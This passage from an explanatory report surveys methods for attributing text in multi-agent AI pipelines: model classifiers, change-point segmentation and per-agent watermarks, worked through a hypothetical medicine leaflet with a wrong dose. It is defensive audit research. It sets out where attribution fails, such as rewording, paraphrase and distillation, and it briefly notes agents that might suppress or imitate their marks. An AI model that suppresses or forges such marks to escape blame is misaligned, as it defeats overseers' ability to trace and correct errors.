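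With about 2,000 programs per task, Anubis was good at distinguishing sets in which at least 90% of the programs came from the suspected model from sets in which at most 20% did. Given one random set of each kind, Anubis would score the first higher more than nine times in ten. The experiments used small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the method needs access to the suspected model's token probabilities. Few disputes involve 2,000 answers to the same request. A clinic with 2,000 different leaflets, for example, couldn't use Anubis directly because each leaflet answers a different prompt.

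### Short passages

The harmful part of a document is often a single sentence, so attribution may have to work on short text. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy in identifying the model rose with the length of the text and levelled off after about 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. Limiting four open models to answers of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

Their classifiers could identify the right model about half the time from the first token alone. This is less useful in a pipeline, because the first word of a chatbot's answer is often part of a stock opening such as "Certainly", which a pipeline normally removes. The researchers also shortened the texts by keeping only their beginnings, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would work on a sentence from the middle.

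The leaflet's dosing sentence has perhaps twenty words, and several of them (the name of the medicine, the dose, "per kilogram") would be the same whoever wrote it. None of these studies supports a confident attribution from such a sentence. The investigator can test the leaflet as a whole instead, but that test would probably miss a dosing sentence that the clinic's employee had pasted in from somewhere else. Finding where the source changes within a text is a separate task with its own methods.

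### The author is not on the list

A closed-set method, which always names one of its candidates, can make consistent errors when the true author is not among them. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and then gave the classifier that model's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An investigator who tests ten leaflets and gets "ChatGPT" for eight of them therefore can't treat the agreement as confirmation, because ten leaflets by a single model missing from the candidates could give the same result.

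If a passage fits none of the candidate models well, that is good evidence that its author is missing from the list. In an experiment with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the only candidates, Ko and colleagues checked whether any adapted version of Qwen assigned the passage a higher probability than plain Qwen did. None did for 68.2% of texts from Falcon3-7B and 74.6% of texts from Granite-3.0-8B, both unlisted models. But the same was true of at most 0.4% of texts from seven newer unlisted models from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi, so a good fit is not evidence that the author is on the list.

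### The model is a new version

A new release causes more errors for some model families than for others. When both domain and version were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while it correctly attributed more than 92% of Claude's own. If all five families had written equally many texts, at most 57% of those that ATLAS attributed to Claude would really have been Claude's. An attribution to Claude was therefore much less reliable than the overall accuracy of 74.27% suggests, and a defendant whose model is often credited with other models' texts has good reason to ask for the error rates for each model. How to express such figures as evidential strength is a question for the final report.

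La Cava and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested methods on languages not used in training. Methods trained on English attributed too many texts to OPT-30B, and methods trained on Russian attributed too many to Eagle-7B. The researchers think methods default to these two models in uncertain cases because the models' text is less varied.

An attribution method can fail on text from a model version newer than those it was trained on, and this failure is hard to detect from the passage alone. The investigator has to compare the passage's date with the release dates of the versions used in training, then test the method on text known to come from the new version. Accuracy generally fell with each later release, so a method that worked last year may need retraining.

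### One model learned from another

Developers often train one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"), which is called distillation. The student picks up the teacher's writing habits. Ko and colleagues tested six public student models whose developers had named the teacher. ATLAS attributed most of each student's texts to the teacher's family, from 63.3% for a Qwen model trained on Gemini's outputs to 93.6% for one trained on GPT's. Both of these students are versions of Qwen3-8B, so the teacher mattered more than the model the developers started from.

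This is useful for finding out where a model came from, but it can mislead someone investigating a leaflet. If the finding is "GPT", a small open model may have written the text on the clinic's own computer, without any involvement from OpenAI. Sun and colleagues observed the same effect in training. They could tell two models apart 96.5% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time after training the base versions of both on the same ChatGPT dialogues, where guessing gives 50%.

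Resemblance doesn't prove distillation either. With only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from, ATLAS attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. Nobody has publicly established that either model was trained on output from these families, and Ko and colleagues present the result as exploratory. Investigators should therefore add models like DeepSeek and Kimi to the candidates whenever the clinic could have used them.

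### Two agents share a model

If the research agent and the editing agent both use model A, matching a passage to model A doesn't show which agent wrote it, and differences in their settings leave very little trace in the text. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that a single Llama model had produced using different methods of choosing the next token. They were right at most 59.6% of the time for any pair of methods. Among five temperatures, they were right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

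Two agents' writing may be easier to tell apart if they have different instructions. An investigator can test this by running both agents on the same material and training a classifier on their outputs. If the classifier can't tell which agent wrote these known texts, it can't identify the author of the disputed ones either.

### A second model reworded the text

Sun and colleagues' results seem to suggest that a test of the leaflet could still identify model B, which drafted the dosing sentence, even after model A reworded it. A classifier identified the original model for 91.4% of answers after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased them, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. However, Tripto and colleagues had found that classifiers mostly attribute a paraphrased text to the model that paraphrased it.

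Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on answers that a single model had paraphrased. The paraphraser's style was the same in every text and couldn't help separate the sources, so the classifier had to use what was left of the original, such as which points an answer made and how much detail it gave. A classifier trained on unedited text doesn't learn to ignore the paraphraser's style.

To test whether model B wrote the draft that model A edited, the investigator therefore needs training examples in which different models wrote the draft and model A always edited it under the clinic's instructions. Even then, some of the choice of content may point to model A, because the writing agent worked from a research note by model A.

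### A person edited or imitated a model

Text that mixes human and machine writing is the hardest to attribute in these studies. OpenTuringBench, an older collection with seven open models, includes texts in which models revised and continued human writing. ATLAS identified the right model for 41.92% of them, compared with 32.36% for the best earlier method and about 14% for guessing. On ordinary news articles by the same models, ATLAS was right 99.80% of the time. The test doesn't cover human edits to a model's draft, where accuracy presumably depends on how much the person changes.

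If a person may have written the whole passage, adding "human" as a candidate helps in ordinary cases. In the hardest MAABench test, ATLAS could detect 97.25% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. But the people who wrote the human texts weren't trying to write like a chatbot. An employee who has approved thousands of leaflets may well have picked up their style, and one who wants a new leaflet to match the others has reason to copy it. The best check is the clinic's logs. If they are complete and no agent's output contains the sentence, a person probably added it.

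Anyone who wants to hide a text's origin can disguise its style, so a stylistic match is weaker evidence when somebody had a motive to mislead.

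## Finding where one author's text ends and another's begins

Tests that identify a model treat a passage as a whole, so their results are easiest to interpret when the passage has a single author. A pipeline's output often has several authors, so an investigator can look for change points, where one author stops and another begins, and then test each part separately.

People find it hard to tell where one author's text ends and another's begins. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which readers looked for the one place where a model had taken over from a human writer, and found it in 23.4% of cases. Most automatic methods also look for a switch between a person and a model.

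### Scoring each sentence

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, turn a document into a sequence of numbers by scoring each sentence with a detector. One such detector, Fast-DetectGPT, has a language model read the sentence token by token. At each token, it takes the log-probability of the actual token and subtracts the average log-probability that the model would expect if it were choosing the token itself. The score for a sentence of *n* tokens is the average difference:

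score = (1/*n*) × the sum over all tokens of (actual log-probability − expected log-probability)

Text from a model tends to score higher than text from a person.

Suppose a person wrote the first four sentences of a text and a model wrote the last four, and the scores are

0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0

The simplest method is to set a threshold, say 0.6, and attribute every sentence that scores above it to the model. That works here. But suppose the second sentence is "Shake well before use." A person wrote it, but a language model can easily predict every word, so it scores 1.5 instead of 0.3 and the threshold gives three boundaries instead of one: before the second sentence, after it, and at the real switch.

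Short sentences often cause such errors because the score averages over few tokens. If each token adds about the same amount of independent noise, the score of a 5-token sentence has twice the standard deviation of a 20-token sentence's score. In Li and colleagues' tests on stories with one real boundary, applying a threshold to each sentence's score produced an average of 12.5 extra boundaries.

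### The CUSUM statistic

Change-point detection avoids judging sentences one at a time. It borrows a statistic called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") from the analysis of time series, where it helps to find sudden shifts in a measurement. For a possible split with *n*₁ sentences before it and *n*₂ after it,

CUSUM = √(*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)) × |average score before − average score after|

The square root favours splits with plenty of text on both sides, because the average of one or two sentences can easily differ from the rest by chance.

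In the original eight scores, the first four average 0.2 and the last four average 1.0, so splitting after the fourth sentence gives √(4 × 4 / 8) × 0.8 = 1.13. The next best split, after the fifth sentence, gives 0.95. CUSUM therefore correctly places the boundary after the fourth sentence.

When the second sentence scores 1.5, the real split gives only 0.707, and a false one after the first sentence gives 0.695. Slightly different scores would have reversed the order. Li and colleagues' remedy is to give each sentence a weight that reflects how reliable its score is:

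weighted CUSUM = √(*w*₁*w*₂ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)) × |weighted average before − weighted average after|

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the total weights on the two sides. If "Shake well before use" has a weight of 0.2 and the other sentences have a weight of 1, the real split gives 1.00 and the false one 0.61.

In theory, the best weight is 1/*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the sentence's score. Li and colleagues either estimate this from the detector or substitute the sentence's length or squared length. Squared length worked best in their comparison on stories.

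### From scores to labelled passages

A real document may have any number of boundaries, so the method has to search for them:

1. It draws many random stretches of the document (200 in the experiments) and calculates the weighted CUSUM for every possible split in each.
2. It keeps the stretches whose best split exceeds a threshold, and picks the one with the smallest total weight. A short stretch is unlikely to contain two boundaries, which could partly cancel each other out.
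3. It puts a boundary at the best split in that stretch, then repeats the search separately on the text before and after it. It stops when no stretch exceeds the threshold.
4. It scores each of the resulting passages as a whole and sorts them into two groups. It labels the higher-scoring group as machine-written and the other as human.

With a threshold of 0.75, the smallest stretch that qualifies in the example runs from the third sentence to the sixth. Its best split is after the fourth sentence, with a value of 0.80. Nothing on either side of that boundary qualifies, so the search stops with the right answer. Without weights, the first two sentences alone would give 0.99 and the second and third would give 0.92, so the search would wrongly put a boundary on each side of "Shake well before use", as the simple threshold did.

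The fourth step creates a problem for pipelines because it sorts the text into two groups. If the method finds any boundary, it labels some of the text human. If models wrote the entire leaflet, a single false boundary would be enough to attribute part of it to a person, and the clinic's employee is the obvious candidate. If the method finds no boundary, it applies the detector to the whole document.

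### The limit on precision

Li and colleagues also prove how precise any such method can be. Let *μ*ₘ be the average score of the model's sentences and *μ*ₕ that of the person's. Measure the error as the total weight of the sentences between the true boundary and the reported one. If a method is to stay within some maximum error with probability 1 − *δ*, that maximum can't in general be smaller than

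*c* × log(1/*δ*) / (*μ*ₘ − *μ*ₕ)²

where *c* is a constant. If longer sentences have proportionally more reliable scores, the total weight is in effect a number of tokens. Halving the gap between the two authors' scores therefore quadruples the number of tokens by which the boundary may be off.

The amount of text around a boundary also matters. The weighted method is guaranteed to find every boundary only if the squared gap in scores, multiplied by the total weight of the smallest passage, exceeds a certain level. If an author's scores are half as far from the neighbours', that author must have written four times as much for the guarantee to apply.

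The weighted method reaches the lower bound up to constant factors, so a better search can't improve the result much, but a better detector can because it widens the gap. Since the proof leaves the constants unspecified, the clinic can't use it to calculate how many words it needs. The basic version also assumes that the sentences' scores are independent and have known variances, although an extension allows estimated variances and limited dependence.

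### How accurate the boundaries are

The percentage of correctly labelled words is a poor measure of how well a method finds boundaries. In a 300-word essay, placing a boundary four words off mislabels only about 1% of the words. Sai Teja and colleagues trained a neural network on school essays in which ChatGPT had replaced some of the pupils' sentences. The network labelled 98.7% of tokens correctly, but its F1 score for boundaries, which penalises both missed and false ones, was 0.806.

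WindowDiff gives partial credit for near misses. It slides a window of fixed length *k* along a text of *T* sentences, counts the true and reported boundaries inside the window at each position, and averages the difference:

WindowDiff = (1/(*T* − *k*)) × the sum over all positions of |true count − reported count|

A perfect result is 0. In the eight-sentence example, a window that spans three gaps between sentences has five positions. Reporting the boundary one sentence too late makes the counts differ at two of those positions, which gives 0.4. Reporting no boundary gives 0.6. Many false boundaries can push the value above 1.

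Li and colleagues took 100 human-written documents from each of three collections and had models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 write part of each one. They report WindowDiff results for documents with one boundary.

| Method | WikiQA (Wikipedia text) | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change points | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted change points | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Threshold for each sentence | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
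| Asking the model that wrote the text | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| TextTiling | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

TextTiling looks for changes of topic and found none in these documents, so its scores serve as a baseline for reporting no boundaries. Compared with that baseline, the weighted method did well on news but barely beat it on stories, where it also reported 2.6 boundaries too many on average. Asking the model which sentences it had written scored worse than the baseline.

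Weighting made almost no difference in this test. It helped when the researchers used whole paragraphs and varied their length from one sentence to eight, and it helped more as the lengths became more uneven. It would presumably also help with a leaflet that mixes full paragraphs with phrases like "Keep out of reach of children".

### Choosing the number of boundaries

In Li and colleagues' method, the threshold determines how many boundaries the search reports. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LA-CPD*, instead compare complete divisions of a document with zero, one, two or three cuts. For each number of cuts, their method finds the positions that minimise

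*β* × (spread of scores within the passages) − *α* × (contrast at the cuts)

where *α* and *β* are adjustable. The spread is the weighted sum of squared differences between each sentence's score and the average for its passage. The contrast at a cut compares up to six sentences before it with up to six after it, and equals the square of the weighted CUSUM for those sentences. It is large when the scores shift and stay shifted, and a single stray sentence has less effect on it.

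The method finds the best positions by dynamic programming, which solves the problem for the beginning of the document and reuses those answers for longer and longer parts. It then has to choose the number of cuts. More cuts always allow a closer fit, so it adds a penalty and picks the number *k* that minimises

*n* × log(*R*/*n*) + 10(*k* + 1)

where *n* is the number of sentences and *R* is the spread that remains. In a document of 20 sentences, an extra cut has to reduce the spread by about 39% to be worthwhile. With 40 sentences, 22% is enough.

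Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 documents based on human-written stories and news articles. A fifth were entirely human-written. In the rest, GPT-5.5 had continued the text or filled gaps in it, creating one to three boundaries in each document. All the methods in the table used the same sentence scores. The F1 score counts a reported machine-written passage as correct only if the sentences it shares with a real one make up more than half of all the sentences that appear in either passage.

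| Measure | Weighted method with a similar penalty | LA-CPD | LA-CPD when given the number of boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled correctly | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.866 |
| F1 for machine-written passages | 0.552 | 0.600 | 0.736 |
| WindowDiff | 0.270 | 0.231 | 0.186 |
| Sentences labelled correctly in wholly human documents | 0.786 | 0.907 | 1.000 |

The contrast term accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, LA-CPD labelled only 71.5% of sentences correctly.

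LA-CPD labels a document human whenever it makes no cuts. If it correctly found no boundary between human and machine text in a document written entirely by a model, it would label every sentence human. The test set contained no such documents, so the figure of 0.907 for human documents does not reflect this error. The output of an AI pipeline may well be machine-written throughout, so the method is unsafe to use on it without another test.

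Knowing the number of boundaries helped considerably, although about a quarter of the gain in sentence accuracy came from the human-written documents, where knowing that there are no boundaries is enough to label every sentence correctly. On another set, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had continued Wikipedia text, LA-CPD labelled 89.4% of sentences correctly when given the number of boundaries, but only 55.2% without it. Even an incomplete log can therefore be useful. If it shows that the employee pasted in one block of text, there can be at most two boundaries around that block.

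LA-CPD did worst on a machine-written passage between two human ones. Its F1 was 0.338, and only 0.456 when it was given the number of boundaries. The employee's pasted paragraph would be the reverse, a human passage between two machine-written ones, and there is little reason to expect that case to be easier.

### Several people, several models

Sorting passages into "human" and "machine" isn't enough when a text has more than two authors. PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions, includes a more general task in which systems decide, for each pair of neighbouring sentences, whether the author changes between them, without having to identify the authors.

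*Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) reports how well twelve teams detected changes of author in documents that combined sentences from Reddit posts. The best macro-F1 was 0.959 on the easy documents, where a change of topic often signalled a change of author. It was 0.825 on the medium documents and 0.830 on the hard ones, in which every sentence was about the same topic. Always answering "no change" would have scored about 0.45. On the hard documents, most systems' scores rose with the number of authors.

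The 2026 competition used stories that borrow characters and settings from existing works, and accuracy fell sharply when topics no longer helped tell authors apart. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) combined two language models in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* and scored 1.000 on the easy documents, 0.718 on the medium ones and 0.769 on the hard ones. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers also tuned their system on these documents.

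Even a macro-F1 of 0.718 overstates performance at detecting changes of author, because it averages the F1 for "change" and the F1 for "no change". According to *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for measuring writing style, up to about 96% of pairs of neighbouring sentences in the medium set have the same author. With so few changes, the F1 for "no change" is close to 1 for almost any sensible system, so an average of 0.718 implies an F1 of only about 0.45 for "change".

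Performance also depends on genre. Sung and colleagues built further documents from sentences by two to four authors and trained their classifiers on each genre separately. The best F1 was 0.913 for posts from science and technology forums but 0.694 for instructions, the genre closest to a medicine leaflet. Instructions have a standard format and vocabulary, which leaves authors less room to differ.

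In all these documents, someone other than the authors combined the sentences. Sung and colleagues point out that such documents don't represent the work of people who write a text together and try to make it flow. An editing agent's job is to make text flow, so its output should be harder to divide by author than a string of Reddit comments.

Separating model A from model B needs a different score. Li and colleagues' search works with any score that tends to differ between authors, so an investigator could use the difference between a sentence's log-probability under a model of A's writing and under a model of B's. ATLAS, which identifies model families, already calculates such probabilities. With three or more models, one number per sentence may not be enough. The tests described here don't show how well this would work, and the lower bound means that passages must be longer if two models'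 scores are closer together than a person's and a model's. If the operators watermarked their agents' text, an investigator could run the same kind of search on the watermark scores instead.

### Sentences with more than one author

The rules of PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) state that every sentence has a single author. Li et al. and Yang et al. also give each sentence one label in their main tests. This assumption often fails in a pipeline because one agent drafts a sentence and another rewrites it.

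Labeling smaller units of text solves part of the problem. Sai Teja and colleagues' network labels individual tokens, so it can find a boundary in the middle of a sentence. On reviews that a person had begun and a model had finished, it missed the boundary by an average of 8.5 words, while the best detector without special training missed it by 42.4. But this approach still requires a point where one author stops and the other takes over, and a draft has no such point if an editor has replaced half its words and changed their order.

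CoAuthor is a collection of 1,445 stories and essays written by 63 people who could ask GPT-3 for suggestions at any point. The text editor logged what each person typed, which suggestions they accepted and how they changed them. Researchers could therefore label each sentence as human-written, machine-written or jointly written.

Li and colleagues adapted their method to CoAuthor by sorting passages into three groups by score and labelling the middle group as joint work. The method's WindowDiff was 0.36, slightly better than the 0.39 of a network trained on CoAuthor itself, and it placed about 2.7 too few boundaries per document. WindowDiff measures only boundary placement, so this result doesn't establish that the method recognised joint writing. A middle score is also weak evidence of joint writing, because a plain sentence by one author can receive the same score. The CoAuthor labels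 are reliable because they come from a log, which an investigator with only the finished text doesn't have.

Another approach describes authorship in layers. *Beyond the Final Actor*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI text, distinguishes the creator of a text from its editor. This fits the leaflet better than a single label, since the writing agent created the dose sentence and the editing agent reworked it. However, a scheme that only distinguishes people from machines would correctly classify the sentence as machine-created and machine-edited without separating model A from model B.

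EditLens, another recent method, estimates how much AI has edited a text. This may help to show whether a person's essay is still mostly their own, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of harm. For example, moving a decimal point in a medicine leaflet barely changes the text but can multiply the stated dose by ten.

Even classifying a whole text by how a person and a machine collaborated on it is difficult. *Overview of the 'Voight-Kampff' Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025) describes a competition with six categories, including deeply mixed text and machine-written text that a person then edited. The best of 21 systems had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the best baseline.

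### What segmentation would find in the leaflet

Suppose the writing agent on model B drafted all 20 sentences of the leaflet, and the editing agent on model A reworded only the tenth, which gives the dose. A method that separates human text from machine text should find no boundary, because models wrote everything. If it found no boundary, LA-CPD would label the whole leaflet human.

A score that separates A from B might do better. Say the dose sentence scores 1.0 and the others 0.2. Four sentences by A next to four by B would give a CUSUM of 1.13, as in the earlier example, but a single sentence can't give more than 0.8 however much text surrounds it. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also catch ordinary sentences with unusual scores. With the settings Yang and colleagues used, LA-CPD couldn't isolate the sentence at any threshold, because every passage must have at least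 six sentences. At best, it would attribute the dose sentence and five of its neighbours to model A.

If the editing agent reworded every sentence, there would be no boundary to find. Even when a method finds the right boundary, it identifies only which model worded the dose sentence, not where the 0.5 came from.

Segmentation is more useful for longer insertions. If the whole dosing section differed in style from the rest of the leaflet, the investigator would have good reason to ask the employee where that section came from.

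## Marking each agent's text in advance

Writing style is rarely enough to tell apart two agents that share a model or to pick out one reworded sentence. An operator who expects to need to attribute text later can add stronger evidence with a watermark, a statistical signal that software puts into text as the model generates it. Detecting the watermark requires the right key, which is usually secret.

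### How a keyed watermark works

As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain, a common kind of watermark changes how a model chooses each token, in three steps:

1. The software combines the key with the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division changes from token to token.
2. It raises the logit (the model's raw score) of every green token by a fixed amount, which makes green tokens slightly more likely.
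3. The model picks its next token from the altered probabilities.

Readers don't notice the watermark, because the model could have written any of these words anyway. A detector with the same key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a short paragraph that has eight places where another word would have done. Seven of the eight words match the key in the marked version, compared with four in ordinary text.

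Eight words are too few to prove anything, since ordinary text would match at least seven times out of eight about 3.5% of the time. But suppose a longer text has 80 such places and 70 of them match, where chance would give 40. The result is then

*z* = (70 − 40) / √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 6.7

standard deviations above what chance predicts, which would happen in fewer than one unmarked text in a billion.

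Detection therefore depends on how long the text is and how much choice the model had. Once the writing agent has chosen a dose, it has almost no choice about how to write the number. A watermark marks the wording around "0.5 mg" but leaves the number almost unmarked.

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, gives each one a number calculated from the key and the preceding tokens, and chooses among them in a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers. The detector recalculates the numbers and averages them over the text. In one configuration, the watermark does not change the probability of any single answer.

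### One key for each agent

If the clinic gives each agent its own key, a watermark test can show which agent wrote a text. The research agent and the editing agent would leave different marks even though both run on model A. The clinic can calculate the keys when it needs them instead of storing each one. In *KVMARK* (2026), which protects the internal data that agents on one model pass to each other, the operator keeps one master secret and calculates each agent's key from that secret and the name of the agent's role. Under this scheme, ten copies of the editing agent would share a key unless the clinic added an instance identifier to the calculation.

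Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), which Nian and colleagues proposed in March 2026 in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, uses such keys to divide a finished text among its agents:

1. *Key.* An agent's identity determines a pattern of small increases and decreases. Together with the preceding token, it also determines a way of shuffling the vocabulary.
2. *Altered probabilities.* At each token, the software shuffles the vocabulary, adds the pattern to the logits and reverses the shuffle. The agent then picks a token as usual, with a slight preference for those that its own pattern raises.
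3. *Score for each agent.* An auditor who holds all the keys looks up *x*ⱼ(*a*), the value of agent *a*'s pattern at token *j*, and averages it over a window of *w* = 64 tokens:

   score(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × the sum of *x*ⱼ(*a*) over the *w* tokens starting at *t*

The window moves forward 16 tokens at a time. The agent that wrote the text should have a clearly positive score, and the others should score close to zero.
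4. *Change points.* At each position, the auditor subtracts the second-highest score from the highest. This lead tends to shrink where the window straddles a boundary, because the window contains both agents' marks. A CUSUM search uses changes in the lead to place the boundaries.
5. *Label.* The auditor attributes each passage to the agent whose scores dominate it.

Suppose one window of the leaflet scores 0.21 for the editing agent, 0.02 for the writing agent and −0.01 for the research agent. The editing agent leads by 0.19. If it keeps a similar lead until the end of the page, the auditor attributes the whole stretch to the editing agent.

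### Tests with four to six agents

Nian and colleagues tested IET on conversations among four, five or six agents, all running on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The agents were connected in a chain, a star or a tree, which gave nine settings with 484 conversations each. The table shows the share of tokens that each method attributed to the right agent.

| Method | Lowest and highest accuracy in the nine settings |
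|---|---|
| IET | 0.818–0.867 |
| KGW, a green-list watermark, with one key per agent | 0.786–0.827 |
| Unigram, a simpler green-list watermark, with one key per agent | 0.744–0.842 |
| Best method without marks | 0.729–0.766 |
| Asking GPT-5-mini | 0.192–0.321 |
| Asking DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.198–0.297 |

The best method without marks compares the text with samples of each agent's writing and assumes that an agent usually writes for a while before another takes over. Asking a language model which agent wrote the text was hardly better than guessing, which would score 0.25 with four agents and 0.17 with six. Giving each agent a key accounts for roughly half of IET's advantage over the best unmarked method, since KGW also does this and gains that much. IET was much better than KGW at recovering which agent's text followed which. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, IET scored at least 0.912 in every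 setting, while KGW never scored above 0.617.

A window of 64 tokens worked best. Shorter windows are noisier, and longer ones blur the boundaries. The leaflet's dosing sentence fills less than half a window, so its score would always include neighbouring sentences. If the editing agent reworded only that sentence, IET could easily miss the change.

The marks didn't measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems. But each test had only 100 problems, so a loss of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

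### When the agents' names are missing

Nian and colleagues also used the marks to repair damaged records. They took logs from Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs, and renamed every agent "Agent". A small language model then tried to identify the agent responsible for the failure, using the three log-reading methods that Zhang and co-authors introduced with the benchmark.

| Way of reading the log | Names intact | Names removed | Names recovered from marks |
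|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The scores near zero are partly due to the scoring method. Even a judge that spots the mistake can't name the right agent when all the agents have the same name. The marks solve much of that problem, but the scores remain far below those with intact names.

One reason is that the marks must now name the responsible agent correctly, and the judge must then choose that agent. If the marks were right 85% of the time and nothing else had been lost, the all-at-once judge should have scored about 0.85 × 54.3% = 46%. It scored 24.5%, so something else must also have gone wrong. Wrong names on the surrounding steps probably confuse the judge about who was supposed to do what. The researchers also removed system prompts that revealed an agent's identity, and a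 watermark can't restore those. The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

The marks, which identify only who wrote each message, helped even less with finding the faulty step, raising accuracy by 1.0 to 4.4 percentage points.

### What the method assumes

IET requires every agent to apply its own key honestly. Nian and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that suppress or imitate a mark. This assumption is reasonable if the clinic runs all the agents itself, but less so if a supplier runs one of them and expects to be blamed for its errors.

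The operator also needs to control generation, because the software has to change the model's logits at every token. The clinic could do this with an open model on its own computers. Customers of a hosted model usually can't, so the vendor would have to apply the key for them.

The auditor needs a trustworthy registry that lists each agent's key and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Unused keys reduce accuracy only slightly, from 0.863 with 4 keys to 0.860 with 12. A missing key is more serious, because IET as described is a closed-set method and would attribute even a paragraph that the employee typed to a registered agent. To avoid this, the auditor would have to set a minimum score that unmarked text rarely reaches.

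Finally, the method requires that nobody rewrite the text too heavily. In a test with four agents and known boundaries, cutting a quarter of the text lowered token accuracy by 0.6%. Translating the text into French and back lowered it by 2.4%, translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text by 5.6%. These losses are small, but the round trips restored much of the original wording, which would be lost if the clinic printed its leaflet in Spanish. The tests also don't cover the usual case in a pipeline, where a second agent with its own key rewrites the first agent's draft.

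In that situation, the survival of the writing agent's mark depends on how much the editing agent changes. If the editing agent copies a sentence word for word, the mark survives because the tokens are still those the writing agent chose. If the editing agent rewords the sentence, it chooses new tokens under its own key. The marks in the leaflet's dosing sentence would therefore identify the editing agent at best.

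Some harmful results are actions rather than text. When software turns an agent's decision into a tool call, most of the tokens that carried the watermark disappear, according to *TRACE* (2026), whose method marks the agent's choice of actions instead. Marking actions is difficult when only one tool suits the task, because pushing the agent toward another makes it worse at its job. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) describes several such methods and calls it an open question how reliably anyone can recover the marks when an agent's circumstances keep changing.

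### False accusations

A detector can miss text that an agent wrote, which leaves the investigator without an answer, or attribute text to an agent that didn't write it, which gives them a wrong answer. Lowering the threshold for a match makes missed detections less likely but false attributions more likely.

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, define both errors precisely. They imagine a ledger that records every prompt and response, and a fixed rule that uses the ledger to decide whether a text is attributable to the model. Let *R* = 1 if the rule attributes the text to the model, and *V* = 1 if the watermark detector does.

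- Missed detection: *R* = 1 and *V* = 0
- False accusation: *R* = 0 and *V* = 1

A watermark is "faithful" if *V* and *R* almost always agree, even on texts written by someone who has used the model and the detector many times. Earlier work usually guaranteed only that a detector would rarely flag text written independently of the key. Song and Shahabi consider this guarantee too weak because most people now read and reuse text from models.

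The rule also has to exclude copied text. If a user asks a model to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, the ledger records the page as the model's response, even though the model didn't compose it. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a text chosen in advance almost never become attributable to the model, whatever anyone asks it to write. In practice, the rule has to reject passages that the model was very likely to produce from its prompt. "Keep out of reach of children" would not count as the editing agent's text, and neither would a dose that it copied.

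Researchers have shown that a faithful watermark is possible for a very simple model that outputs random bits. For real language models, the scheme they examine limits missed detections but can't rule out false accusations. The mark is harder to embed when some tokens are much more likely than others, so the detector has to tolerate more differences and may accept a text that differs too much from anything the model wrote.

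Even an accurate detector can lead to a false accusation if the investigator uses it to answer the wrong question. Suppose the agents had correctly written 0.05 mg and the employee later changed it to 0.5 mg. One altered number barely affects a watermark, so the detector would still correctly attribute the leaflet's wording to an agent. Anyone who took this as proof that the agent had made the error would blame the wrong party. Song and Shahabi describe a stricter scheme that embeds a digital signature of each block of text in the next one. If the dose was in a signed block, changing it would make the check fail, but correcting a comma in that block would too.

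False accusations also become more likely with every key the investigator tries. Suppose the employee wrote a paragraph without AI and the clinic tests it against ten agents' keys, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one key appears to match is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

To keep the overall risk near 1%, the clinic would have to limit each test to about 0.1%, which makes missed detections more likely.

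*TextSeal* (2026) argues that a detector for legal use needs a false-alarm rate that can be calculated, so it avoids trained classifiers, whose results depend on their training examples. *Watermarking* (2026) sets separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a provider and wrongly ruling out the provider. Google's published detector has two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for scores between them. An uncertain result for the leaflet should not count against the agent.

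### Provider-wide marks and signed metadata

A model provider can also watermark everything its models write. This requires no effort from the clinic, but the watermark identifies only the provider. If the research and editing agents both ran on Claude, their text would carry the same kind of mark. An employee's own paragraph would also carry it after Claude had edited it, as Anthropic acknowledges. In principle, a provider could give each customer a separate key and trace text to that customer. Anthropic says its mark contains no identifying information, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can check how it assigns keys.

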